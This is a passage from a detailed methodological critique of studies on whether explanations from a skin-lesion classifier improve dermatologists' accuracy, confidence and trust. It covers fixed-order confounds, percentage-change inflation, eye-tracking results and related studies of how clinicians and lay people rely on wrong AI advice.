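Chanda and colleagues also attribute the association to vocabulary. In their reply to a reviewer in the *Peer Review File*, they say that dermatologists familiar with the descriptive terms gained more than those who were not. However, the reported comparison uses general experience with dermoscopy, and a dermatologist can have decades of experience and still use terms such as "veil" and "atypical network" instead of the descriptive ones. All participants had access to a document that translated between the two vocabularies, but the study does not report who used it. To test this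 explanation, researchers would have to ask participants which terms they normally use and compare clinicians with similar experience.

### Confidence and trust

The differences in confidence and trust, which the paper's title mentions, were statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12.25% (95% interval 9.06 to 15.74%) and trust by 17.52% (13.74 to 21.6%), compared with plain AI support. The average ratings changed very little, even though these percentages sound substantial.

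| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Plain AI support | Explained support | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, all readings | 7.52 | 7.78 | +0.26 |
| Confidence, strong evidence of a criterion | 7.54 | 7.82 | +0.28 |
| Confidence, no strong evidence | 7.47 | 7.69 | +0.22 |
| Trust, all readings | 6.72 | 6.96 | +0.24 |
| Trust, strong evidence of a criterion | 6.74 | 6.95 | +0.21 |
| Trust, no strong evidence | 6.67 | 6.96 | +0.29 |

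Compared with plain AI support, confidence rose by 0.26 points and trust by 0.24 points, or about 3.5% each. The trust figure comes from the overall averages; calculating it from the two subgroups gives 0.23 because of rounding. A clinician who rated every fourth lesion one point higher, and the rest the same, would produce a change of this size.

Plain AI support raised confidence much more, by 0.86 points, from 6.66 without AI to 7.52. In an earlier study, AI support did not raise confidence. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because participants in that study saw overconfident scores, whereas theirs saw calibrated ones. But their participants saw no scores in the second phase, so calibration cannot have produced the 0.86-point rise. At most, clinicians may have benefited from not seeing misleading scores.

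The certainty wording had little visible effect. In the third phase, clinicians were slightly more confident when the display reported strong evidence (7.82 against 7.69, P = 0.039). In the second phase, when clinicians had no information about certainty, their confidence already differed by 0.07 points for the same lesions, though this was not significant. The wording can therefore account for only about 0.06 of the 0.13-point difference in the third phase. Trust was practically the same with and without strong evidence, and it rose at least as much for lesions where the classifier's certainty was lower.

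Agreement with the classifier mattered far more to trust. Clinicians gave an average trust rating of 7.55 when their diagnosis matched the classifier's and 4.8 when it did not. They also agreed with it slightly more often in the third phase, in 79.5% of readings compared with 77.1%. If each extra agreement raised trust by the 2.75-point difference between those ratings, the increase in agreement would raise average trust by about 0.07 points, more than a quarter of the observed rise. Clinicians could equally have agreed more because they trusted the classifier more.

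### How 3.5% can become 12% or 17%

The paper reports comparing the ratings for each image. A natural way to summarize such a comparison is to calculate the percentage change for each reading and average the results, which can give a much larger figure than comparing the two average ratings.

Suppose a clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 for one lesion and falls from 8 to 7 for another. Her average rating rises from 5 to 5.5, an increase of 10%. The individual changes are +100% and −12.5%, which average +43.75%. The rise counts for far more than the fall in this average because it starts from a low rating.

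This asymmetry is extreme on a scale from 1 to 10, where a rating can rise by as much as 900% but can't fall by more than 90%. If one rating goes from 1 to 8 and another from 8 to 1, the average stays the same, but the percentage changes are +700% and −87.5%. With 39 such pairs among the study's 1,714 readings, the average percentage change in trust would rise by 14 points, the whole gap between 3.5% and 17.5%, without any change in average trust. Swings this large need not be common, since smaller ones have the same kind of effect. They are also plausible, because clinicians who changed their diagnosis between phases would often have gone from disagreeing with the classifier to agreeing with it, or the reverse.

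The published percentages probably come from this calculation, but the paper does not give its formula. The public dataset, *HAM10000 expert-annotated explanations and pseudonymized reader study data*, includes the clinicians' confidence and trust ratings for each image and could be used to check. According to its description, the third and 13th images in each set are identical, which can cause errors when matching readings between phases. The published count shows no sign of this error, since it equals 116 clinicians times 15 images, minus the 26 readings removed because of poor image quality.

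Even a correctly calculated average of percentages would be a poor summary, because the ratings have no true zero and the percentages depend on how the scale is numbered. If the same ten options were numbered 0 to 9, the rise in average confidence would be 4.0% instead of 3.5%, and the percentage change from the lowest rating would be undefined. The difference in points avoids these problems.

The significance tests also treated the 1,714 readings as independent, although each clinician contributed about 15. The accuracy comparison avoids this problem by using one result per clinician. A clinician who felt more positive in December might have raised all her ratings together, which would make the readings much less informative than the tests assumed. Allowing for this would widen the interval for the rise in confidence, but probably not enough to include zero. If the changes within each clinician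 had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would run from roughly 6 to 19% instead of 9 to 16%. The ratings very likely rose between the two phases, but it is less clear that the explanations caused the rise.

### The fixed order

All the clinicians had plain AI support before explained support, so the effect of the explanations cannot be separated from the effect of seeing the lesions again. By the third phase, they had already diagnosed the same lesions twice, and in the first phase they had spent about two minutes on each, choosing criteria and drawing outlines. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same, but someone who has traced the streaks on a lesion may well recognise it a few weeks later, especially if it appears in the same place in the sequence.

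Clinicians had also seen the classifier's advice before. A clinician who read "melanoma" next to the brown lesion in November saw the same diagnosis in December. Seeing it twice could make her more confident in the diagnosis and more trusting of the classifier, even without an explanation. The third phase also began with a video on how to interpret the explanations, so participants could easily guess that the researchers were interested in their reactions to the explanations.

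The fixed order could have biased the accuracy result in either direction. The explanations contributed less than the measured 0.9 points if practice improved the clinicians' diagnoses, but they may have contributed more if the clinicians had lost interest by the third round. The methods mention no feedback on the correct diagnoses, and its absence would have limited how much the clinicians learned. For the same reason, practice is unlikely to explain most of the 6.1-point gain from plain AI support, although the order was fixed there as well.

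Familiarity would probably raise the confidence and trust ratings, the direction the researchers predicted. The observed rises are only about a quarter of a point, so a small effect of repetition could explain much of them. If half the clinicians had received plain AI support a second time instead of explanations, and their confidence had risen by 0.15 points, the explanations would account for only 0.11 of the 0.26-point rise.

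A control group of this kind would have solved the problem. Another option is a crossover design, in which half the participants receive explained support first and the other half plain support. Ideally, each participant would see new lesions in each phase, with the sets rotated so that every lesion appears equally often with each kind of support. Otherwise, clinicians who had seen a lesion with its explanation might remember the explanation when they later diagnosed the same lesion without it.

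Chanda and colleagues repeated one image within each set to measure how much a clinician's answers vary when the support stays the same. This could have given a partial check, but the paper reports no result. Each clinician saw only one repeat, ten images after the original, so this could not have shown how much answers vary over several weeks.

Neither reviewer in the *Peer Review File* mentions the order of the phases. The first, an expert in melanoma pathology, found the methods and analysis well done and noted only the artificial conditions. The second, an expert in machine learning, raised ten points, mostly about the classifier and the display. Chanda and colleagues list artificial conditions among the study's limitations but do not discuss the fixed order.

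The researchers registered their hypotheses, exclusion criteria and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, before collecting data. Registration makes it harder to choose a favourable outcome or drop inconvenient participants after seeing the results, and the researchers did report an accuracy result that disappointed them. But registration cannot separate two causes that the study's design combines.

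### Self-reported ratings and a combined explanation

Participants reported their own confidence and trust in an online survey, with nothing at stake. A clinician who rates trust at 8 might still hesitate to leave a mole in place on the classifier's advice. The participants were also an unusually receptive group, recruited partly through the team's own network and offered credit as collaborators on the paper. Because the same people rated both phases, this need not have biased the comparison, but enthusiasm for research on explained AI could have raised their ratings once the explanations appeared.

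The third phase introduced the names of the criteria, the outlines and the certainty wording together. According to the *Peer Review File*, when a reviewer asked why, Chanda and colleagues replied that highlighting regions alone would not have closed the interpretability gap, and that they wanted the system to explain a diagnosis as a dermatologist would. Their advisers preferred this combination, and most respondents to a separate survey by their group favoured explanations that combine images and text. The team added that computer vision research lacked studies of whether combined explanations work better than single ones.

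These are good reasons for building the display, but they don't show which part of it affected the clinicians. The paper attributes the results only to the combination and leaves the separate effects to future work. Confidence and trust ratings rose by similar amounts whether or not the display reported strong evidence, so the certainty wording may have had little effect on them. The names and the outlines always appeared together, so the ratings can't separate their effects.

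Researchers could separate the effects of the names and the outlines by showing some clinicians only the names, some only the outlines and some both. The outlines-only group would also test the confirmation-bias argument against heat maps, because an unnamed outline is a heat map reduced to its hottest area. If that argument is right, these clinicians would fill in the missing criterion themselves, and their trust might rise as much as if the system had named it.

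## Repeating the comparison with eye tracking in 2025

Between December 2023 and June 2024, the German Cancer Research Center ran a second reader study, which asked dermatologists only for diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, because ratings of confidence and trust can reflect what participants think the researchers expect. This time, explanations produced a small but statistically significant gain in accuracy.

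### Two phases and two kinds of eye tracker

In the first phase, each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images with the classifier's diagnosis beside each one. At least two weeks later (three on average), they diagnosed the same images in the same order, now with explanations. The study had no phase without AI, so it cannot show how much the classifier's diagnoses alone helped.

Each of the three sets of images contained eight melanomas and eight nevi, for a total of 48 lesions, but the readers did not know this split. The researchers kept the sets small because readers in a pilot study had tired when given more than 20 images. For the brown lesion from the earlier sections, the explained screen might show "melanoma", the words "radial lines at the lesion margin" and an outline around the lower left. It would not mention the dark area, because readers saw only the criterion the classifier was most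 confident about.

Most participants worked at their own computers while software tracked their eyes through a webcam. Another 25 did the same task on site with a more precise, dedicated eye tracker. According to the paper's methods, 53 webcam participants finished the first phase and three missed the deadline for the second, which leaves 50, but the accuracy results include 51, for a total of 76 across both groups. The discrepancy hardly matters, because one reader getting two more images right would raise the overall average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

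It matters more whether both phases showed the same diagnoses. The 2024 paper states that its plain support was the explainable classifier's output without the explanations. The 2025 paper says the second phase added an explanation to the AI's diagnosis, which suggests the same arrangement, but its abstract compares the system with "a standard AI system lacking explanatory features". If the first phase used the plain ResNet50, which was 2.9 points less accurate on internal test images, more accurate diagnoses in the second phase could account for part of the gain.

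### A gain of less than half an image per reader

| Readers | Plain AI support | Explained support | Gain in points | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (76) | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 | 0.013 |
| Webcam (51) | 77.8% | 81.0% | 3.2 | 0.018 |
| Dedicated device (25) | 84.0% | 86.3% | 2.3 | 0.31 |

With equal numbers of melanomas and nevi, each correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points to balanced accuracy. A gain of 2.8 points therefore means 0.45 more correct diagnoses per reader, from an average of 12.8 out of 16 to 13.2. Accuracy improved for 34 readers, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

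The overall P value implies a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.0 points. For the device group alone, the interval is about −2 to +7 points, so its result is not significant but is consistent with the webcam result. The device group was more accurate in both phases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the controlled setting helped or that the two groups attracted different people.

These tests account for differences between readers but not between lesions. About 25 people saw each lesion, assuming that the device readers were also divided evenly among the three sets. The whole gain could have come from just two lesions, if explanations had helped 17 more readers with each of them and made no difference to the other 46. There would then be no reason to expect the same gain on new lesions. This was less of a problem for the 2024 study because it used 196 lesions.

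The gain also varied across readers. Chanda and colleagues report the same overall accuracy in their September 2024 preprint, and a supplement to it groups 61 of the 76 dermatologists by years of experience.

| Experience | Readers | Plain AI support | Explained support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 years | 12 | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| 3–5 years | 14 | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| 5–10 years | 13 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Over 10 years | 22 | 80.0% | 80.4% |

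Together, these 61 readers gained about 1.6 points. For the overall gain to be 2.8, the 15 readers missing from the table must have gained about 7.5 points on average, accounting for more than half of the total improvement. They may have had less than a year of experience, or the researchers may not have known their experience. If the 61 varied as much as the full group, their gain would not be significant on its own. This doesn't justify discarding the other 15, but the main result depends heavily on them, and the paper gives little information about them.

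Among the 61 readers, experience was not related to the size of the gain (correlation −0.08, P = 0.55). In 2024, readers with more experience in dermoscopy tended to gain more. Chanda and colleagues point out that in 2024 they measured experience by how regularly people used dermoscopy, and in 2025 by years as a dermatologist. Neither correlation is strong enough to show who benefits most.

### Possible reasons for the difference from 2024

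Only one of the two studies found a significant gain, but the gains (0.9 and 2.8 points) do not differ significantly from each other. The published P values imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for the 1.9-point difference, which gives a P value of about 0.2. A true gain of 2 points in both studies would be compatible with both results, so chance alone may explain the difference.

Chanda and colleagues cite changes in the task, the classifier and the display as reasons. In 2024, readers had to rate their confidence and trust as well as diagnose each lesion, and the extra work may have distracted them. But readers gave these ratings both with and without explanations, so the ratings could have reduced the gain only if they interfered specifically with the use of explanations. The ratings also seem to have taken little time. The researchers estimated that 15 images with ratings and plain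 support would take 10 to 12 minutes in 2024, and they gave the same estimate for 16 images without ratings in 2025.

The 2025 classifier was more accurate on its internal test images than the 2024 classifier (86.5% against 81%). A better classifier should help readers in both phases, so it does not necessarily increase the difference between them. It could do so indirectly, because an explanation that persuades readers to follow the classifier helps more when the classifier is right more often. The main text does not give the classifier's accuracy on the 48 lesions in the study, and with so few lesions it could easily have been five points above or below 86.5%.

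The third change was to show only the criterion with the highest confidence, which is quicker to read and more likely to be correct. But if the 2024 display followed its published cut-off of 0.7, at least 29% of the readings in that study already included just one criterion. The 2024 data could therefore show whether explanations helped more in those readings than in the rest. The comparison would be imperfect, because most of those readings involved lesions for which the classifier had no strong evidence of any criterion.

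The studies also differed in ways that the researchers do not mention as possible reasons. The 2024 readers had selected and outlined criteria on the same lesions before receiving any AI support, so they had already searched for streaks by the time the classifier pointed them out. The 2025 readers had not done this, so a named criterion might have been more likely to draw their attention to something they had missed. The 2024 readers also knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, while the 2025 paper does not mention giving readers this information.

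Because all of these things changed between the studies and none varied within either, the design cannot separate their effects. As in 2024, everyone saw plain support first, so the gain also includes the effect of seeing the lesions again. To test one of the proposed reasons, researchers could randomly assign readers to see either one criterion or all detected criteria, with the same classifier and task. If readers varied as much as in 2025 and each diagnosed 16 images per phase, this trial would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.9 points. Having each person diagnose more images would reduce that number.

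### Related tests by other teams

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2025 comparison or published a detailed critique of it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the 2024 data and confirmed that dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. They also simulated a procedure in which a dermatologist and the classifier diagnose each lesion independently, and a second dermatologist decides between them when they disagree. On the 2024 data, this procedure was about 3 points more accurate than giving dermatologists the classifier's advice.

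That gain is about as large as the one from explanations in 2025. The procedure uses no explanations, but it needs a second dermatologist whenever the first disagrees with the classifier, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used. They obtained the result by recombining diagnoses that people had made alone, so nobody has yet tested the procedure in practice on these lesions.

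Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottleneck models with 12 dermatology clinicians and 104 people playing blackjack. The blackjack players had different kinds of support, some without explanations. Concept explanations led players to agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy. This resembles the 2024 result more than the 2025 one, although choosing a move in a card game is very different from examining a lesion. Because all 12 clinicians received explanations, the study cannot show whether explanations helped them.

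### Fixations with and without explanations

A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one point. Chanda and colleagues used the number of fixations per image as a sign of cognitive load, or mental effort. They compared this number between images where the reader agreed with the classifier and images where the reader disagreed.

| Readers | Plain support, agreed | Plain support, disagreed | Explained support, agreed | Explained support, disagreed |
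|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| Webcam | 8.2 | 13.4 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated device | 19.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

Readers made more fixations when they disagreed with the classifier, in both groups and with both kinds of support. The researchers suggest that disagreement makes readers look more closely. But a difficult lesion could cause both the disagreement and the longer inspection, even if the reader ignored the classifier.

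The webcam figures cover only 353 of the 800 readings expected from 50 people diagnosing 16 images, while the device figures cover all 400 readings. The main text does not explain the missing webcam readings, but about half of the webcam readers probably had no usable recordings. If the software failed more often for people who moved around or looked at the screen for longer, the remaining readers would not be typical of the group.

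Across all recorded readings, the average number of fixations per image rose from about 15.0 with plain support to 17.5 with explanations. The average fixation lasted 309 milliseconds, so the extra 2.5 fixations amount to about 0.8 seconds per image.

This increase is hard to interpret as effort, because the screen with explanations also had more to look at. A reader who sees "radial lines at the lesion margin" has to read the words and may then check the outlined area, which could easily take two or three fixations without making the diagnosis harder. Familiarity might have had the opposite effect, since a reader who remembers a lesion may need to examine it less the second time.

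The trackers recorded where on the screen each fixation fell, so the researchers could have counted fixations on the lesion and on the text separately. The main text reports only totals, but separate counts would show whether readers used the explanation and whether it changed how long they examined the lesion. The researchers could also have shown some readers an equally long sentence with no diagnostic information, to find out how many of the additional fixations came from reading.

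### Experience and difficulty

The researchers also correlated the number of fixations with the reader's years of experience and with the difficulty of the lesion.

| Fixations correlated with | Support | Webcam | Dedicated device | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Plain | −0.40 | −0.78 | −0.44 |
| Experience | Explained | 0.37 | −0.61 | −0.31 |
| Difficulty | Plain | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
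| Difficulty | Explained | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

In the device group, more experienced dermatologists clearly needed fewer fixations, which agrees with earlier eye-tracking research. The relationship was somewhat weaker with explanations, perhaps because experts and beginners had the same text to read. The webcam results are unreliable because neither correlation with experience is significant, the positive value may be a misprint, and the correlation of −0.40 shrinks to −0.07 when outliers are included.

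The difficulty score measures disagreement among readers. It is highest when they split evenly over a lesion and zero when they all agree. A melanoma that every reader mistakes for a nevus would therefore count as one of the easiest lesions in the study.

With plain support, readers made slightly more fixations on difficult lesions. With explanations, the correlation between difficulty and number of fixations is 0.13 and statistically significant in both the dedicated-device group and the webcam group, but it seems to disappear (0.01) when the groups are combined. Combining them can hide a correlation because the dedicated device recorded about twice as many fixations as the webcam.

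Suppose webcam readers make 8 fixations on easy lesions and 10 on difficult ones, while device readers make 22 and 24. Each group makes two more fixations on difficult lesions, but if device readers contribute 60% of the easy readings and only 46% of the difficult ones, the combined average is 16.4 for both kinds of lesion. Something similar may have happened in the study, since the device readers were more accurate and so probably disagreed with one another less.

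The separate correlations are therefore more informative than the combined one. In the webcam group, the correlation fell from 0.24 with plain support to 0.13 with explained support, while in the device group it rose from 0.11 to 0.13. These results do not consistently suggest that explanations made difficult lesions easier to assess.

### The press release on effort and fatigue

The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) presented the eye-tracking results much more favourably to the public. According to its *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, explanations reduced the effort difficult cases required, and dermatologists showed "significantly less fatigue" when assessing them.

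The claim about effort probably comes from the combined correlation of 0.01. Even if that figure were reliable, it would show only that readers made about as many fixations on difficult lesions as on easy ones, perhaps because they looked at the easy ones for longer. When readers disagreed with the classifier, their fixations rose from 19.6 to 22.7 with explanations. Chanda and colleagues write in the paper that explanations "did not reduce the cognitive load but perhaps redirected it".

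The paper reports no measure of fatigue. The researchers could have looked for fatigue by comparing accuracy or fixations on the first and last images of each set, but they would learn little from a 10 to 12 minute session about fatigue over a day in a busy clinic. The press release also quotes the senior author, Titus Brinker, saying that the results show an increase in diagnostic confidence. The 2025 study did not ask readers how confident they were, so the evidence for that claim must come from the 2024 ratings.

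## Judging whether the added trust is warranted

Higher trust in a classifier helps patients only if clinicians rely on it appropriately, following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The 2024 study recorded how often clinicians agreed with the classifier, both overall and when it was wrong, which is enough to estimate roughly how appropriate their reliance was.

### From agreement to accuracy

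With only two possible diagnoses, a clinician is correct if she agrees with a right diagnosis or disagrees with a wrong one. Her accuracy is therefore

A = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

where p is the classifier's accuracy, R is the share of its right diagnoses that she agrees with, and W is the share of its wrong diagnoses that she agrees with. Suppose the classifier is right about 80 of 100 lesions. If she agrees with 70 of those 80 diagnoses and with 10 of the 20 wrong ones, she is correct about 70 + 10 = 80 lesions, the same number as if she had copied every answer. She can beat the classifier only by overruling more wrong diagnoses than right ones.

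In the study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations raised clinicians' overall agreement with the classifier from 77.1% to 79.5%, a statistically significant increase (95% interval 0.65 to 4.2 points). Their agreement with the classifier's mistakes also rose, from 63% to 67.9%, but not significantly (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9 points, P = 0.126).

The paper does not report how often clinicians agreed with right diagnoses, but the formula gives an estimate. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 81% on the test set, and each clinician saw as many melanomas as nevi, so p should be close to 0.81. With plain support, clinicians agreed with a wrong diagnosis in 0.19 × 63 = 12.0 of every 100 readings. The other 65.1 agreements must be with right diagnoses, so R is 65.1 / 81, or 80.4%. The same calculation for explained support gives 82.2%.

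| Estimated readings per 100 | Plain AI support | Explained support | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right diagnosis | 65.1 | 66.6 | +1.5 |
| Overruled a right diagnosis | 15.9 | 14.4 | −1.5 |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 12.0 | 12.9 | +0.9 |
| Overruled a wrong diagnosis | 7.0 | 6.1 | −0.9 |
| Correct in total (from unrounded values) | 72.2 | 72.7 | +0.5 |

The totals are close to the balanced accuracies the study measured, 72.3% and 73.2%. They don't match exactly, probably because the study averaged agreement over clinicians who had each seen a different number of mistakes.

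The additional agreement improved accuracy only a little because too much of it was with wrong diagnoses. The classifier was wrong about only 19% of lesions, but this estimate attributes almost 40% of the additional agreement to those lesions.

Clinicians might have done as well by agreeing with the classifier more often at random. With plain support, the classifier was right in about 69% of the cases where they disagreed with it (15.9 out of 22.9). Switching 2.4 randomly chosen disagreements per 100 readings to agreements would have added 1.66 correct diagnoses and lost 0.74, a net gain of about 0.9 points, which matches the gain the study measured. An explanation that helped clinicians recognise good advice should have produced a larger gain.

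The margins of error are wide, however, because the classifier misclassified only about 37 of the 196 lesions, or two to three of the 14 that each clinician saw. The formula gives a 1.7-point loss in accuracy if agreement with mistakes rose by 10.9 points, the upper end of the interval, and a 2.9-point gain if it fell by 1.2 points, the lower end.

The effect also depends on how often the classifier is right. If explanations always raised R by 1.8 points and W by 4.9, they would improve accuracy only when the classifier was right more than about 73% of the time. With a classifier that was right 95% of the time, the gain would be 1.5 points.

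A clinician can agree with the classifier without relying on it, because she may reach the same diagnosis by herself. Lesions that mislead a classifier probably mislead people too. If the brown lesion from the earlier sections turned out to be a nevus, its irregular streaks might have led a clinician to call it a melanoma before she saw any advice. Comparing her later diagnoses with those she made in the first phase, without AI support, would show how often the advice changed her mind. The main text does not report this comparison.

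### What trust depended on

In the 2024 ratings, trust depended mostly on whether the clinician agreed with the classifier's diagnosis (7.55 when they agreed, 4.8 when they didn't). This is partly automatic, since a clinician who has just answered "melanoma" can hardly express complete trust in "nevus".

If the added trust were warranted, clinicians would trust correct diagnoses clearly more than wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues do not compare trust in the two. If trust depended only on agreement, the estimates above would imply average trust ratings with explanations of about 7.1 for correct diagnoses and 6.7 for wrong ones. With plain support, the ratings would be 7.0 and 6.5.

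The researchers expected clinicians to trust the classifier more when it detected the same criteria they had selected in the first phase. They tested this only on readings where the clinician and the classifier gave the same diagnosis, so that agreement on the diagnosis could not produce the result. The rank correlation between trust and shared criteria was 0.087 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15), which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in the ranks. With trust ratings from the second phase, when clinicians saw no explanations, the correlation was −0.05 and not significant.

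The correlation was stronger when both had diagnosed melanoma (0.23) and slightly negative when both had diagnosed a nevus (−0.10). Chanda and colleagues attribute the result on nevi to the label "melanoma simulator". They argue that no human would have given this explanation so often, and cite work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who found that people consider a machine more accurate when it makes errors similar to their own. That might explain why trust did not rise with shared criteria, but it does not obviously explain the negative correlation, which was statistically significant (P = 0.01).

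The paper reports inconsistent numbers of readings for these correlations. It gives 871 for the two diagnoses together, but 567 for melanoma and 505 for nevus, which add up to 1,072. Elsewhere it gives 366 for melanoma, which would make the total correct, but the width of the interval published with the melanoma correlation fits 567 better. The melanoma correlation of 0.23 would be significant with either number.

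Even a strong correlation between shared criteria and trust would not show that the trust was warranted. A clinician who has mistaken hairs for streaks may well trust a classifier that made the same mistake. Shared criteria would be a good reason for trust only if the classifier was right more often when its criteria matched the clinician's, and the paper does not test this.

Chanda and colleagues included the classifier's stated certainty so that clinicians could judge when to disregard a prediction, but it had no visible effect on trust. Clinicians may have been right to ignore it, because the main text does not report whether predictions described as having strong evidence were more accurate.

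### Wrong advice in a larger experiment

Chanda and colleagues called for research on how clinicians respond to wrong predictions. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation in 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a post from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

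One group saw only the classifier's diagnosis and how confident it was. The other groups saw the diagnosis with a Grad-CAM heat map, with similar images that had the same label, or with a list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. The researchers also randomly varied whether participants made their own diagnosis before or after seeing the advice.

The physicians examined ordinary photographs, mainly of eczema, pityriasis rosea (a common rash), Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and listed up to three possible diagnoses. The classifier was correct about 79% of the time. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was correct in 11.5% of cases, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and 17.7 with GPT-4V's reasons, but this difference was not significant (P = 0.27).

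When the advice was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training, and Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that incorrect assistance did not mislead clinicians. The result is weaker evidence than these claims suggest, because an accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall much further. The scoring can also hide reliance on bad advice. If a physician replaces her own wrong answer with a different wrong answer from the classifier, she has followed it, but she scores zero both times. The formula for two diagnoses does not apply here, because overruling a wrong diagnosis does not necessarily make her correct.

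The physicians also underused the classifier's advice. The classifier was right about four in five cases of the main diseases, but even with its help, the physicians' first answer was correct in only a third. The share of their lists that included the correct diagnosis rose much more than their first-answer accuracy, from 16.1% to about 60%, which suggests that they often listed the classifier's diagnosis below their own.

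Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they gave no correct answer on any case where the classifier was wrong. This measure works badly on a task this hard. A physician who ignores the classifier and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing both cases if there are two, or a 69% chance of missing all three if there are three, and would then count as deferential. The definition also partly guarantees another finding, that deferential participants were less accurate without AI, because less accurate people are less likely to get any of those cases right.

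By that measure, physicians appeared more deferential if they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis. The share rose by 19 percentage points in the group given GPT-4V's reasons, but that is only about four people, because the study divided 153 physicians among eight groups. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Columbia DBMI still presents the greater deference as a weakness in physicians' resistance to error.

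The heat maps and GPT-4V's reasons both significantly raised physicians' confidence, by about 3 points, even though the diagnosis alone had improved accuracy the most. But confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy when physicians saw GPT-4V's reasons than when they had no AI (0.49 compared with 0.08), and this benefit remained when the classifier was wrong. If physicians are less confident when they are wrong, they are more likely to ask for a second opinion.

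The lay participants had a task closer to the one in the German studies. Each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or nevus, and the researchers chose images so that the classifier got ten right and two wrong. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

| Support | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
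| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

GPT-4V's reasons helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Their overall effect was positive because the classifier was right five times as often as it was wrong. Lay people who reacted the same way to a classifier with accuracy below about 61% would do better without it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, told MIT News that a wrong model "hurts performance more than it helps performance when the model is right".

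The classifier made the diagnosis without GPT-4V. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked for reasons based on the ABCDE rule, a public checklist of signs such as asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colours. When the classifier called an atypical nevus a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that it rarely invented signs but often cited ambiguous ones. A criteria-based explanation can mislead in the same way, because the streaks it lists can really be present in a nevus.

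### Sketches as explanations

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heat map with a line drawing. A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts, Grad-CAM locates them, and a program draws curved strokes over the important areas. The program then adjusts the strokes until the drawing's CLIP embedding is close to the embeddings of both the photograph and the predicted diagnosis. According to the abstract, the sketches better supported lay people's diagnoses of skin lesions, but the claim does not cover dermatologists.

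The method could make wrong advice more convincing. If the classifier has called a nevus a melanoma, the program pulls the sketch towards "melanoma" and may exaggerate whatever looks malignant. Zhang and colleagues describe the sketch as a rationalisation that goes beyond the original classifier. They ran a timed test, using pictures of facial expressions, of whether people could infer the classifier's label from the sketch. A sketch that clearly conveyed a wrong label would do well on that test, so the test cannot show whether sketches help people rely on the classifier appropriately.

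### Should validation replace explanation?

Ghassemi is also the researcher from the opening section who would have developers test classifiers thoroughly and leave explanations out. Chanda and colleagues want both, because they expect explanations to help clinicians build justified trust and diagnose more accurately. They also cite a survey in which clinicians asked to know which characteristics determined a model's output, and write that European data protection law requires algorithmic decisions to be interpretable. These are reasons to offer explanations, but they don't show that explanations improve diagnoses.

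A clinician can learn from testing how accurate the classifier is. If she knows that it is more accurate than she is and she cannot recognise its mistakes, her best policy is to follow it every time. An explanation can improve on that policy only by helping her to recognise mistakes. The 2024 results give no sign that explanations did this, since clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses at least as often with explanations as without them. The reply by Chanda and colleagues therefore describes a benefit that explanations should have but have not been shown to have.

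The same results count against the case for testing alone. The clinicians knew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity when they used plain support, yet by the estimate above they overruled more than twice as many right diagnoses as wrong ones. Knowing its average accuracy evidently didn't make them follow it when they should have.

Average accuracy also varies between clinics. The 2025 classifier's balanced accuracy was almost 10 points lower on images from an outside clinic than on internal ones. A dermatologist at such a clinic would benefit from a warning when the classifier may be wrong about a particular lesion. An explanation that names streaks where she sees none might serve as that warning, but only if such mismatches are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Researchers could check this with existing images by asking dermatologists who have not seen the diagnosis whether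 each named criterion is present.

Both sides can accept that explanations don't prove clinical reliability, as the 2026 review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* advises, and that a classifier needs testing whether or not it provides explanations. But testing a classifier alone doesn't measure R and W, which describe what clinicians do with its advice. Allen and colleagues found that only three of 37 papers on AI for melanoma diagnosis from 2019, and three of 93 from 2023, compared dermatologists' performance with and without AI.

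All nine papers, including three that the reviewers found through references, reported better accuracy with AI. One study was done in a clinic, where AI support reduced unnecessary removals of benign nevi by 19.2%. The review's account of that study does not mention explanations, so at least some of the benefit that Chanda and colleagues want from explanations may be available without them.

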